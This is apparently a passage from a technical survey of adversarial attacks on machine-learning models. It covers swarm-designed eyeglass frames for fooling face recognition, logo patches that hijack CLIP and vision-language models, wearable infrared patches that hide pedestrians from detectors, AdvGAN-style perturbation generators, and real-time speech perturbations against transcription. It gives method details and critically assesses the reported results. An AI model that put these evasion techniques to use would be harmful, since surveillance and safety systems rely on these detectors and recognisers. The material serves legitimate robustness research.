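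When the target is missing from the list, the program first tries to impersonate the person in second place. If a new name appears along the way, it tries to impersonate that person next, starting from the particles that produced the name. Sharif and colleagues hoped that these intermediate targets would lead the swarm to a region where the real target appeared on the list.

They tried four pairs of people, two of them chosen because the target was not on the list at the start, and ran each attack three times. All 12 runs succeeded, with averages of 25, 59, 109 and 134 queries for the four pairs. The swarm had 25 particles, so for the easiest pair, one of the first random glasses designs was apparently enough every time. This is less surprising because the system could recognise only ten people, and an attack on a service with thousands would probably be harder.

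Sharif and colleagues printed and wore only the frames they made with gradient descent, not those made with the particle swarm. They ran gradient descent against two networks of their own, one that recognised 10 people and one that recognised 143. Three of the researchers wore the printed frames indoors, at a fixed distance from the camera and with neutral expressions.

Avoiding recognition was easy. In five of six trials, the network misidentified the wearer in at least 97% of images. In the sixth, the standard frames failed on every image, but larger ones worked on 80%. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable, with success rates of 100%, 100%, 88%, 88%, 16% and 16%. When the researchers set the networks to reject uncertain matches, the two 100% rates held, but the others fell to 75%, 48%, 0% and 0%.

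The same study shows why an attack that works on a digital image may not survive printing. When the researchers could alter the whole face digitally, an average change of 1.7 on the 0-to-255 scale was enough, but printing and scanning alone introduced an average error of 22.9. They therefore gave the printed frames bold colours and used the gradient search to optimise them over many photographs at once. That search also penalised abrupt colour changes and colours the printer couldn't reproduce, but the swarm's objective did not.

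Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, later produced eyeglass frames that were more robust and less conspicuous. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) reports that attacks on unfamiliar commercial systems remain difficult without queries. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test commercial cameras. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, used queries to design a physical forehead patch. They ran a greedy search with about 10,000 queries to one face recognition model, and report that the patch also fooled a second model.

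### Recolouring a logo

LoSA, a newer swarm attack, targets vision-language models, which relate images to text. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests it mainly on CLIP, which scores how well an image matches each of a list of phrases such as "a photo of a horse". The attacker has two images of the same scene, one in visible light and one in infrared, and sees all the scores for both. The attack adds a well-known logo to both images and recolours it inside its outline. It succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose for both images.

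Each particle consists of 20 numbers.

| Numbers | What they control |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | Horizontal position, vertical position and size |
| 9 | How the colour varies inside the outline |
| 2 | How sharply the two colours meet, and how much area each gets |
| 6 | The two colours, as red, green and blue values |

One of the nine weights scales a pattern that is strongest at the logo's edge and fades inwards. The other eight scale smooth patterns that fit the logo's shape, similar to the slowest vibrations of a drum with that outline. The weighted sum at each point sets the mix of the two colours there.

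For each image, the program computes a margin $\Delta$, which is the target's score minus the best rival's, divided by the spread of all the scores. A positive margin means that the target wins. The margin becomes a loss, $\ell = \log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, and the swarm minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\max} + 0.25\,\ell_{\min} + 0.25\,|\Delta_v - \Delta_i|$$

where $v$ and $i$ stand for visible and infrared, and $\ell_{\max}$ and $\ell_{\min}$ are the larger and smaller of the two losses. Suppose one design has margins of 1.0 in visible light and −0.5 in infrared. Its losses are 0.31 and 0.97, and the total is 0.97 + 0.08 + 0.375 = 1.43. A design with margins of 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.82. The swarm prefers the second design, which barely wins in both images, to the first, which wins easily in one and loses in the other.

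The attack uses 20 particles for up to 200 rounds, so it can try up to 4,000 designs per image pair, which takes up to 8,000 model evaluations. It stops early once both margins reach 0.05. The table shows how often each attack made the model give the chosen answer for both images.

| Dataset | LoSA | TOUAP | UNIPatch | CDUPatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RGBDT500 | 44.67% | 2.00% | 1.00% | 2.67% |
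| LasHeR | 71.00% | 9.00% | 0.33% | 0.00% |
| COCO | 29.09% | 3.03% | 0.61% | 1.82% |
| CrowdHuman | 90.00% | 10.00% | 1.82% | 4.09% |

LoSA also succeeded on 46% to 65% of pairs when Zhang and colleagues ran it separately against three other versions of CLIP.

### What the logo results leave open

LoSA did far better than the other three attacks, but they were designed for a different purpose. TOUAP, UNIPatch (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*) and CDUPatch (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *CDUPatch*) all try to make a detector miss an object. Zhang and colleagues adapted them to push CLIP towards a chosen answer. TOUAP had reached 98.17% on its original task but never exceeded 10.39% on this one with any dataset or version of CLIP. TOUAP also uses PSO, so the comparison gives little evidence about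 the value of the swarm.

The choice of logo also helps LoSA. The published examples pair Evernote's elephant with the answer "elephant" and Ferrari's horse with "horse". When Zhang and colleagues removed all the patterns inside the outline, which by their formulas leaves a single flat colour, the attack still succeeded on 50.39% of pairs, compared with 71.17% for the full version. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from placing a silhouette of a suitable size and colour in the image. The comparison doesn't include the logo in its original colours, so the benefit of recolouring it is unclear.

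The evidence is weakest for the infrared half of the result. Zhang and colleagues never photographed a logo with an infrared camera. They used a small network, trained on examples from an image generator, to predict how each colour would look in infrared. Long and colleagues, by contrast, trained the equivalent part of CDUPatch on simultaneous visible and infrared photographs of printed boards. Zhang and colleagues also don't say where they got the infrared versions of COCO and CrowdHuman, which are collections of ordinary photographs.

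Colours differ in infrared mainly because dark surfaces absorb more sunlight and get warmer. According to Long and colleagues, black absorbs about 90% of sunlight and white about 20%. In their formula for surface temperature, colour has no effect without sunlight, so a printed LoSA logo might look almost uniform to an infrared camera at night or indoors. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the infrared pattern with plain grey, joint success fell from 71.17% to 42.34%.

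The attack would face other problems if its logos were printed. It optimises a new logo for each image pair, using a single unaltered view, but a printed logo has to work as its wearer moves. The logo may also extend beyond the person or object, which is easy in an edited image but not on a shirt. Zhang and colleagues leave physical tests to future work.

### Transfer and removal

Zhang and colleagues reused the altered images, without further optimisation, on six models that write captions and answer questions. On average, the target appeared as a real object in 30% of captions for visible-light images and 41% for infrared ones. For questions about which objects were present, the figures were 23% and 47%. The scoring separated real objects from printed designs, so a caption that correctly mentioned a horse logo didn't count.

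This is a limited kind of transfer, because four of the six models use the same image encoder as the CLIP model under attack. Accuracy on general questions fell by only 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of image.

Three defences were meant to find and remove the logo. They cut joint success from 64.47% to 56.84% when given the logo's centre, to 38.95% when given no information about it, and to 21.84% when given its shape and size. Oddly, giving the centre helped less than giving no information, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why. The attacker did not adapt to the defences, so these figures may overstate how well the defences work.

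### An infrared patch that people wore

*Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best physical evidence for a swarm-designed object. Its method, UPPA, hides pedestrians from infrared detectors with a pattern of cold patches on the body. Unlike LoSA, UPPA searches for a universal perturbation, one design that works on many people. The pattern is a 6 × 6 grid of blocks with curved edges, and the swarm search determines which blocks to use and how their edges bend. Fifty particles searched for ten rounds, and the program scored each design across a set of images with simulated movement and camera noise.

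Hu and colleagues then photographed people wearing the patches at distances of 4.8 to 8.4 metres. Against the YOLOv3 detector, the attack succeeded every time up to 6 metres and 85.29% of the time at 8.4 metres. They report an overall rate of 92.59%, although the rates at the individual distances average about 95%.

On edited images, the same attack on the same detector reached only 62.42%. The difference probably comes from the test conditions, since the digital test used street images from a public collection and the physical one used people close to a single camera. Hu and colleagues don't report a physical test with plain cold patches of the same size, which makes it hard to tell how much the design matters. In the digital test, a random search over the same kind of pattern reached 55.41%, which suggests that most of the effect comes from covering part of a warm body with something cold.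 Another search method, differential evolution, reached 61.78%. These percentages fit a test set of 157 pedestrians, which would mean that PSO succeeded on one more pedestrian than differential evolution.

The pattern designed for YOLOv3 was also much less effective against some other detectors, succeeding on about 60% of pedestrians against three of them and 14% against DETR, which uses a transformer. On another dataset, adversarial training cut the pattern's success against YOLOv3 from 86.21% to 28.16%. Success rose to 36.89% when the attacker redesigned the pattern for the retrained detector.

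### How much survives printing

Patches usually lose much of their effect when printed. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, tested patches on five objects, including a car, a stop sign and a cup. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with a printed one. Printed patches therefore had less than a quarter of the digital patches' effect, even with an industrial printer and a camera half a metre away. The researchers attribute the loss to inaccurate colours and camera noise. They used standard attacks with default settings, so patches designed to allow for the printer's colours might lose less.

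Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the colours their printer could produce and used only those to design decals meant to hide vehicles from overhead cameras. They found no effect from the printed decals, but their test could only rule out success rates above 13.3%. The success rate in simulation was 12.1%, so the printed decals may have worked as well as the simulation predicted.

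They also found that much of the apparent success against detectors comes from covering part of the vehicle with anything at all, so a fair test needs a control patch of the same size. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises the many studies that lack one or report only isolated successes. Distance and lighting also affect the results. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision recovered from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to nine metres, and printed patches weakened in brighter light.

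*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) adds every patch to the images digitally. The word "physical" in its title can mislead, because it refers to the kind of attacker assumed.

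## AdvGAN and networks trained to output image perturbations

Nearly all the attacks described so far start a new search for every input. Training a network to output perturbations replaces these searches with a single training run.

AdvGAN, by Xiao and colleagues, trains a network to output image perturbations as part of a GAN. It succeeded in 95% to 99% of attempts against ordinary classifiers of small images, but rarely in more than 20% against adversarially trained ones. Newer generators are designed to fool models that the attacker has never queried. They often fool convolutional networks but fool transformers less often.

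Before AdvGAN, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained networks for the same purpose in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*. Their loss rewarded the network for making the classifier rank the target class first while mostly preserving the order of the other classes. It also penalised the L2 distance from the original image. AdvGAN adds a discriminator meant to make the altered images look real.

### How AdvGAN trains its generator

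The program sends each altered image $x+G(x)$, the original plus the generator's perturbation, to the discriminator $D$ and to the target model $f$. For a targeted attack on class $t$, there are three losses:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell_f(x+G(x),\,t)\big]$$
$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1-D(x+G(x)))]$$
$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0,\; \|G(x)\|_2 - c)\big]$$

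Training adjusts the generator to lower $L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}$, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and adjusts the discriminator to raise it.

The first loss measures how far the target model is from giving the attacker's answer. Xiao and colleagues use the Carlini-Wagner penalty for $\ell_f$. The second is the usual GAN loss, with altered images in place of wholly generated ones. The third penalises perturbations longer than $c$. If $c$ is 2, a perturbation of length 2.5 gets a penalty of 0.5 and one of length 1.8 gets none. This discourages large changes without forbidding them, so Xiao and colleagues also set an L∞ limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10, the latter on a 0-to-255 scale.

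Training needs the target model's gradients because of the first loss. If $W_G$ stands for the generator's weights, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial W_G} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial (x+G(x))} \cdot \frac{\partial G(x)}{\partial W_G}$$

The first factor is the input gradient that FGSM uses to change one image. AdvGAN uses this gradient to update the generator, which also changes the perturbations for other images. After training, the attacker needs only $G$. *GENADA* (2026), an attack on time-series classifiers, describes a variant that first computes and stores perturbations using repeated FGSM steps, then trains a generator to imitate them.

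AdvGAN's generator receives an image but no target class, so an attacker needs a separate generator for each wrong answer.

### Replacing the target with a surrogate

An attacker who lacks the target's gradients can train a surrogate model to give the same outputs as the target, then train the generator against the surrogate. Xiao and colleagues call this static distillation. The surrogate learns to copy the target only on ordinary images, so the two models' outputs may differ on the generator's images, which are unlike the surrogate's training images.

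Dynamic distillation corrects the surrogate as training proceeds. In each round, the program first updates the generator and discriminator against the current surrogate. It then queries the target on the new adversarial examples and updates the surrogate $f$ to match the target $b$ on both kinds of image:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[H\big(f(x),\,b(x)\big) + H\big(f(x+G(x)),\,b(x+G(x))\big)\Big]$$

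Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the surrogate's class probabilities equal the target's. If the generator's perturbation fools only the surrogate, the second term trains the surrogate to resist it, and the generator then has to produce a different one.

The table gives the success rates of all three forms on ordinary classifiers, as Xiao and colleagues report them.

| Target model | Target's gradients | Dynamic distillation | Static distillation |
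| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, model A | 97.9% | 93.4% | 30.7% |
| MNIST, model B | 97.1% | 90.1% | 66.6% |
| MNIST, model C | 98.3% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 94.7% | 78.5% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 99.3% | 81.8% | 13.3% |

The surrogate had the same architecture as model C, which probably explains why static distillation worked so much better there. The choice of architecture mattered far less with dynamic distillation.

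In this form of the attack, the generator still learns from a surrogate and its perturbations have to work on the target, so Xiao and colleagues' claim that the attack does not depend on transfer is true only in a narrow sense. The extra queries make the surrogate a better copy of the target in the region where the generator operates.

The AdvGAN paper does not report how many queries training took. If training made ten passes over 10,000 images, the adversarial examples alone would require 100,000 queries. AdversarialPSO's targeted attack on MNIST averaged 1,882 queries per image, so at that rate AdvGAN would need fewer queries only if the attacker wanted more than about 50 images misclassified as the same wrong class.

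### When the speed pays off

According to Xiao and colleagues, AdvGAN makes 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds. FGSM takes 0.06 seconds, and a Carlini-Wagner-type optimisation attack takes more than three hours. AdvGAN's figure excludes its training time, which Xiao and colleagues don't report.

If training takes ten minutes, the generator would make up the training time after fewer than 60 images compared with the optimisation attack, which needs over ten seconds per image. Compared with FGSM, this would take at least ten million images, so speed alone is little reason to train a generator instead of using FGSM.

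AdvGAN is much faster than the attacks people use to get good transfer, which are slower than FGSM. In *GE-AdvGAN*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured a modified AdvGAN at about 2,218 ImageNet photographs per second, compared with between 1.3 and 13.4 for five gradient attacks on the same type of graphics card. This speed matters most when the attacker has no time to search, as with live speech.

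### Adversarially trained classifiers

Xiao and colleagues made adversarial examples against undefended classifiers, then tested them on adversarially trained versions of the same classifiers without adapting the attack to the defence. The table gives the success rates against versions trained on PGD examples.

| Target model | FGSM | Optimisation attack | AdvGAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
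| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, model C | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 14.9% | 13.9% | 20.8% |

AdvGAN beat both other attacks in four of these five cases, and in all ten cases with two weaker kinds of adversarial training. But all the rates are low. Xiao and colleagues also don't give the defended CIFAR-10 classifiers' error rates on unaltered images, so the CIFAR-10 figures may include images that those classifiers get wrong without an attack.

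They attribute AdvGAN's lead to its altered images being closer to real data. But the comparison tests transfer from an undefended model to a defended one, and the optimisation attack was poorly set up for that. It only tried to raise the target class's score to match the highest score among the other classes, and an example that barely fools one model is unlikely to fool another.

AdvGAN also did better in the black-box comparison. Its success rate against defended MNIST classifiers was 10% to 12%, compared with 2% to 4% for the other two attacks. But AdvGAN could learn from queries to the model under attack, whereas the others had to use examples made against a different model.

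### The 92.76% on the MNIST challenge

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack an adversarially trained MNIST classifier. They published its architecture and training code but kept the weights secret. Entrants submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test digits, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. AdvGAN took first place with a score of 92.76%.

*mnist challenge* (2017), the contest's web page, lists 92.76% as the defended classifier's accuracy on the altered digits, so a lower number is better for the attacker. AdvGAN therefore caused at most 724 errors on 10,000 digits, since the classifier may misread some digits even when they are unaltered. The runner-up, which used PGD against three adversarially trained copies of the network, left the classifier with 93.54% accuracy, or 78 fewer errors. Zhu and colleagues misreport the 92.76% as an attack success rate,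 which would mean that AdvGAN fooled the classifier on nearly all the digits.

When Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN with gradients from a public version of the classifier, that version's accuracy fell to 88.93%. They list 93.66% for PGD, but PGD lowers accuracy further when the attacker repeats it from several starting points. After the secret network was released, 100 steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 92.52% from one start and 89.62% from 50. Most of AdvGAN's apparent lead may therefore come from running PGD with too few restarts, although these figures come from different networks. The best white-box attack on the contest's page, from 2021, still left the secret network with an accuracy of 88.00%.

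### What the discriminator adds

Xiao and colleagues tested whether AdvGAN needs a discriminator when a strict L∞ limit already keeps the altered image close to the original. They removed parts of the loss on MNIST while keeping the limit at 0.3. The attack succeeded in 91.1% of attempts with only the fooling loss and the hinge penalty, and in 98.3% when the discriminator was added. A version that penalised every perturbation in proportion to its length, much like Baluja and Fischer's, reached 86.2%.

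This benefit is surprising because the discriminator only scores how real an image looks, and giving the generator a second objective would normally make it harder to fool the classifier. The discriminator may have made training more stable, or the loss weights may have suited the full version better. Xiao and colleagues report one number for each version and no repeated runs, so the cause is unclear.

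They tested realism separately, on 100 ImageNet-style photographs. AdvGAN made Inception-v3 give a randomly chosen wrong answer for every photograph, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.01. Almost every photograph had a different random target, which would seem to require nearly 100 generators, and they don't explain how they managed this. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw pairs of original and altered photographs for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They picked the altered photograph in 49.4% of 500 choices, about what guessing would give.

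The result is good evidence that people could not see the changes, but not that the discriminator helped. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.01 allows a change of about two and a half steps on the 0-to-255 scale, which few people would notice whatever its pattern. The study also included no images from a generator trained without a discriminator for comparison.

Several later generators omit this realism test. *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) compares the losses of five generators that attack unseen models, and none includes a term that rewards realistic images. These attacks only keep the perturbation within an L∞ limit.

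### Generators trained for transfer

Zhu and colleagues found that plain AdvGAN transfers poorly between large classifiers. They trained it on Inception-v3 for untargeted attacks, with an L∞ limit of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. It fooled ResNet-152 on 48.6% of images and Inception-ResNet-v2 on 15.8%. Their version, GE-AdvGAN, raised these figures to 88.1% and 75.1%.

GE-AdvGAN changes only the gradient that the generator learns from. At each step, the program makes ten or so copies of the altered image, adds noise to them, and randomly strengthens or weakens their frequency components. It then replaces the surrogate's usual gradient with

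$$g = -\,\text{sign}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial L(x_i,y)}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the copies and $L$ is the surrogate's loss for the correct class $y$. (The minus sign is there because training lowers the generator's loss, while the attack aims to raise the surrogate's.) Different models are sensitive to different frequencies, so a direction that works on many versions of an image is less likely to depend on one model's peculiarities.

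The size of the improvement is doubtful because the plain AdvGAN in this comparison fooled Inception-v3, the model it was trained against, only 54.7% of the time. Xiao and colleagues had reached 100% on the same architecture with a much tighter limit on the perturbation and a harder, targeted attack. Poor training of the baseline may explain part of the improvement.

Other researchers changed what the generator tries to disrupt. GAP and CDA, two early transfer generators, use a loss on the surrogate's final output. LTP instead maximises

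$$\|f_l(x) - f_l(x')\|_2^2$$

where $f_l$ is the output of a middle layer, $x$ the original image and $x'$ the altered one. Middle layers respond to textures and simple shapes, which different networks tend to detect in similar ways. BIA does much the same but measures the angle between the two outputs instead of the distance.

Nakka and Alahi noticed that LTP adds nearly the same circular pattern to every image. It hardly changes 424 of the 512 channels (groups of units that detect the same feature) in the layer it attacks. They therefore trained a separate generator for each channel, at first for about 15 minutes on 3% of the training images. They kept the 40 generators that transferred best to a held-out model and trained those fully. The first stage alone comes to about 128 hours of training.

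The table shows how often each attack changed the predicted label. All the generators were trained against VGG16, an older convolutional network, and could change each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Target models | GAP | CDA | BIA | LTP | NAT, one generator | NAT, ten generators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 convolutional | 59.2% | 60.9% | 64.8% | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% |
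| 18 hybrid or efficient | 27.2% | 34.2% | 32.7% | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% |
| 7 transformers | 16.0% | 17.9% | 18.9% | 15.5% | 25.0% | 44.9% |

In the last column, the attacker tries up to ten altered versions of each image and needs only one to succeed. Comparing single generators is fairer, and NAT still leads. Transformers relate patches of an image to each other instead of sliding small filters across it, and patterns learned from a convolutional network disrupt them much less. The generators also worked on bird, aircraft and car classifiers trained on other data, where one NAT generator cut average accuracy from 90.8% to 40.9% and LTP cut it to 50.1%.

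Results for the same generator can vary widely between studies. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) report that LTP fooled the transformer Swin on 94.1% of images, whereas Nakka and Alahi report 17.9%. Wang and colleagues allowed a change of 16 instead of 10, and probably used a different surrogate.

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, LTP's average success rate over eight ordinary models and five defences was 75.1%, and GE-AdvGAN's was 52.2%. A standard gradient attack with momentum averaged 38.3%, though more elaborate gradient attacks did much better. Wang and colleagues caution against comparing different categories of attack directly, partly because an attacker can combine them.

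### Targeted transfer

Making an unseen model give one particular wrong answer is much harder. *Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared per-image gradient attacks with trained generators, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and eight target classes. In the table, SU is the gradient attack that transferred best, and the other three methods are generators that can each target several classes.

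| Attack | Success on Inception-v3 | Average on six other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SU | 99.6% | 4.3% |
| C-GSP | 93.4% | 51.1% |
| CGNC | 96.0% | 52.8% |
| Dual-Flow | 90.1% | 74.0% |

The gradient attack was the best on the surrogate and by far the worst on every other model. A search that handles one image at a time can exploit details of the surrogate that matter only for that image. A generator has to find patterns that work on thousands of images, and these are more likely to resemble features of the target class that other models also recognise.

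Dual-Flow starts with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps, rather than a GAN. The attack moves the original image part of the way towards noise, then uses a retrained version of the model to turn it back into an image that the surrogate assigns to the target class. Finally, it clips the result to the L∞ limit. Dual-Flow is slower than AdvGAN because each example takes several passes through a large network.

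Newer gradient attacks have closed much of the gap. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the best targeted generator, M3D, averaged 46.8% over the ordinary and defended models. It trains against two classifiers at once so that it relies less on features specific to either. L2T, which computes gradients on transformed copies of each image, averaged 56.6%. *AIM* (2025) gives its generator a second image to guide it towards the target class, and averaged 23.2%.

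Sun, Yuan and colleagues, in *Any Target Can be Offense*, also guide the generator with a target picture, which allows it to target classes that were not in its training data. The loss rewards an altered image whose internal features, in a pretrained network, point in the same direction as those of the target picture. After training on 200 ImageNet classes with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the generator's success rate for the other 800 classes was 41.7% on ResNet-50, 26.0% on VGG-19 and only 1.4% on the transformer ViT.

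The same images worked better against two vision-language models. Asked whether the target object was in the picture, Qwen-VL wrongly answered yes for 52.6% of the images and LLaVA for 56.5%, compared with 7% to 8% for unaltered images. Getting a yes to a question that names the object is much easier than getting a classifier to rank that object first among 1,000 classes. In most cases, the models still recognised the original object.

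Strong adversarial training stops most of these attacks. Against the adversarially trained model in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the three targeted generators succeeded on 0.1% to 0.2% of images. Untargeted LTP succeeded on 41.1%, but a basic repeated-gradient attack that transfers badly to other models succeeded on 39.7%, so the model probably makes most of these errors on unaltered images too.

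GE-AdvGAN scored 41.2% there. Zhu and colleagues had reported 70% to 82% against three other adversarially trained models when Inception-v3 was the surrogate. Those three models had undergone a much weaker form of adversarial training, which used examples from the single-step FGSM.

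## Generators that perturb speech in real time

A generator's speed matters more for speech than for photographs, because live speech continues while an attack is being computed. The black-box version of SirenAttack takes between 100 seconds and ten minutes per clip. Most attacks also need the complete recording before they start, as *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) points out, so even a perturbation computed instantly would come too late to alter the recorded words as they were spoken. A live attacker therefore has to prepare a perturbation that works on any speech, or predict one for upcoming speech.

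A perturbation that a trained generator prepares in advance fools classifiers of short clips almost 90% of the time. AudioShield, which protects speakers from automatic transcription, works against many full speech-to-text systems, but its developers haven't published evidence that people can still understand the altered speech.

### One network for every target class

*Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced the fast audio perturbation generator (FAPG), which turns a recording into a perturbation in one pass through a network. The network is a Wave-U-Net, originally designed to separate mixed sounds. It has five blocks that shorten the signal step by step and five that lengthen it again. It works on raw samples and accepts recordings of any length.

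AdvGAN needs a separate generator for each wrong answer. FAPG instead has one shared network and a small array of trainable numbers for each target class. At each training step, the program picks a random target class $t$ and inserts its array in the middle of the network, where the signal is shortest. It clips the network's output $G_t(x)$ to a limit $\tau$, adds it to the recording $x$, and adjusts the network and the array to lower

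$$L = H\big(F(x+G_t(x)),\,t\big) + \beta\,\|G_t(x)\|_2$$

Here $F$ is the target model and $H$ is the cross-entropy. The second term, with $\beta = 0.1$, discourages loud perturbations. The limit starts at 0.1, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, and falls during training to 0.03 for speech and 0.05 for other sounds.

For a system that recognises 109 speakers, separate generators would take up 259 MB of memory, while FAPG's shared network takes up 3.5 MB.

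FAPG has no discriminator, so it is not a GAN. Like AdvGAN, it has losses for fooling the target model and limiting the perturbation, but it lacks AdvGAN's loss that rewards realism.

### Speed and success against gradient attacks

Xie and colleagues tested targeted attacks on classifiers of ten spoken commands, 109 speakers and ten kinds of environmental sound. All the attacks had the same L∞ limits.

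| Task | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | FAPG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commands | 11.9% in 0.05 s | 96.0% in 1.36 s | 97.9% in 9.16 s | 97.8% in 0.05 s |
| Speakers | 1.7% in 0.05 s | 97.5% in 4.33 s | 98.1% in 10.74 s | 98.4% in 0.05 s |
| Sounds | 14.5% in 0.05 s | 91.7% in 1.85 s | 92.6% in 4.69 s | 92.9% in 0.05 s |

FAPG matched the success of the slower attacks and was as fast as FGSM. Its advertised speed-up of 214 times is over the Carlini-Wagner attack on speaker recognition. It was 27 to 87 times faster than PGD. These comparisons leave out the time for training, which needs the target model's gradients.

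The perturbations peaked about 30 dB below the recordings' peaks for speech and about 18 dB below for environmental sounds. The speech figure is close to that for Carlini and Wagner's first audio attack. Xie and colleagues report no listening test, and comparing peaks can make the noise seem fainter than it is, because speech reaches its peak only briefly while the noise may stay near its limit throughout.

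### A perturbation prepared in advance

FAPG still needs the whole clip to generate a perturbation. The universal version, UAPG, starts from a trained FAPG and replaces the recording with a trainable list of numbers $U$, the same length as one clip. Training adjusts only $U$, so that $G_t(U)$ makes the target model output $t$ for as many recordings as possible. The same $U$ works for every target class, and inserting a different class's array into the generator gives a different universal perturbation. The attacker can compute all these perturbations before anyone speaks.

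UAPG succeeded on 89.9% of commands, 89.6% of speaker clips and 86.1% of environmental sounds. Generating perturbations without access to the input therefore lowered the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points.

The generator may contribute little to these rates. In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) optimised a single perturbation directly over a batch of recordings, without a generator, by minimising its loudness plus a Carlini-Wagner penalty. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, this method reached a rate of 85.4% on environmental sounds, less than one percentage point below UAPG.

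UAPG's perturbations also transferred fairly well. When they were made on a surrogate, the target model misclassified 73.5% of commands, 80.5% of speaker clips and 69.3% of environmental sounds. These figures count any wrong answer and may include clips that the target model gets wrong without a perturbation, as it does for about 17% of the environmental sounds.

A live attack would be harder. In these tests, the perturbation and the clip started at the same moment, but a live attacker doesn't know when someone will begin to speak. Xie and colleagues did not test perturbations shifted in time or play any through a loudspeaker.

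### Predicting the next few seconds

*Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) trained a network to predict from recent speech the perturbation that will best disrupt recognition of the speech that follows. Under real-time constraints, its perturbations disrupted DeepSpeech 3.9 times as much as the baselines, measured by word error rate.

*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) added a language model that predicts the next words from the transcript so far. A generator combines this prediction with the audio received so far. With noise 20 dB below the speech, the attack raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, a widely used speech recogniser, from 2% to 35.6%. The same generator without any text raised it to 15.2%.

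Those figures assume no delay, but the system takes 0.6 seconds to produce a three-second perturbation. At a half-second delay, the error rate averages 19.2% with the text and 17.1% without it. At a one-second delay, the averages are 17.0% and 14.2%. The delay therefore reduces the language model's advantage from about 12 points to two or three.

It is also unclear why the text helps, since the attack usually did worse when the generator received the recogniser's own transcript of the coming words instead of a guess. None of the perturbations had much effect on Whisper-small, a recogniser with a different architecture. Its error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4%.

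### A GAN that imitates birdsong

Yakura, Akimoto and Sakuma (2019), in *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers*, used a GAN to make perturbations that people would hear but not find suspicious, such as birds singing in the background. For audio, they used birdsong recordings as the real data and added a loss for fooling the target model to the usual GAN loss. The discriminator receives only the perturbation, whereas AdvGAN's receives the whole altered input. The generator can therefore make a fairly loud sound, as long as it resembles birdsong.

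The attack made a command classifier label one recording of "yes" and one of "no" as "stop". Twenty-five people then listened to the two altered recordings, and all of them wrote down the original words. Six mentioned birds, but nobody found the clips suspicious.

This demonstrates the idea well, but on only two recordings, and Yakura and colleagues give no success rate for audio. Their method also trains the generator for a particular input and target, so it isn't a real-time attack. They had first developed it for images, where it added moths to a stop sign so that a classifier classified the sign as a speed limit.

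### AudioShield: changing the code instead of the sound

A caller may want to stop an eavesdropper from transcribing a phone call automatically. The caller doesn't know which recogniser the eavesdropper uses and can't query it, so the protection has to work on recognisers it wasn't developed against. The person at the other end must still understand the words.

AudioShield, which Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) present in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, passes the speech through VITS, a text-to-speech model that can also take recordings as input. The encoder $E$ turns the recording into a latent code, and the decoder $D$ turns a code back into sound. AudioShield adds a universal perturbation $\delta$ between the two:

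$$x' = D(E(x) + \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.5$$

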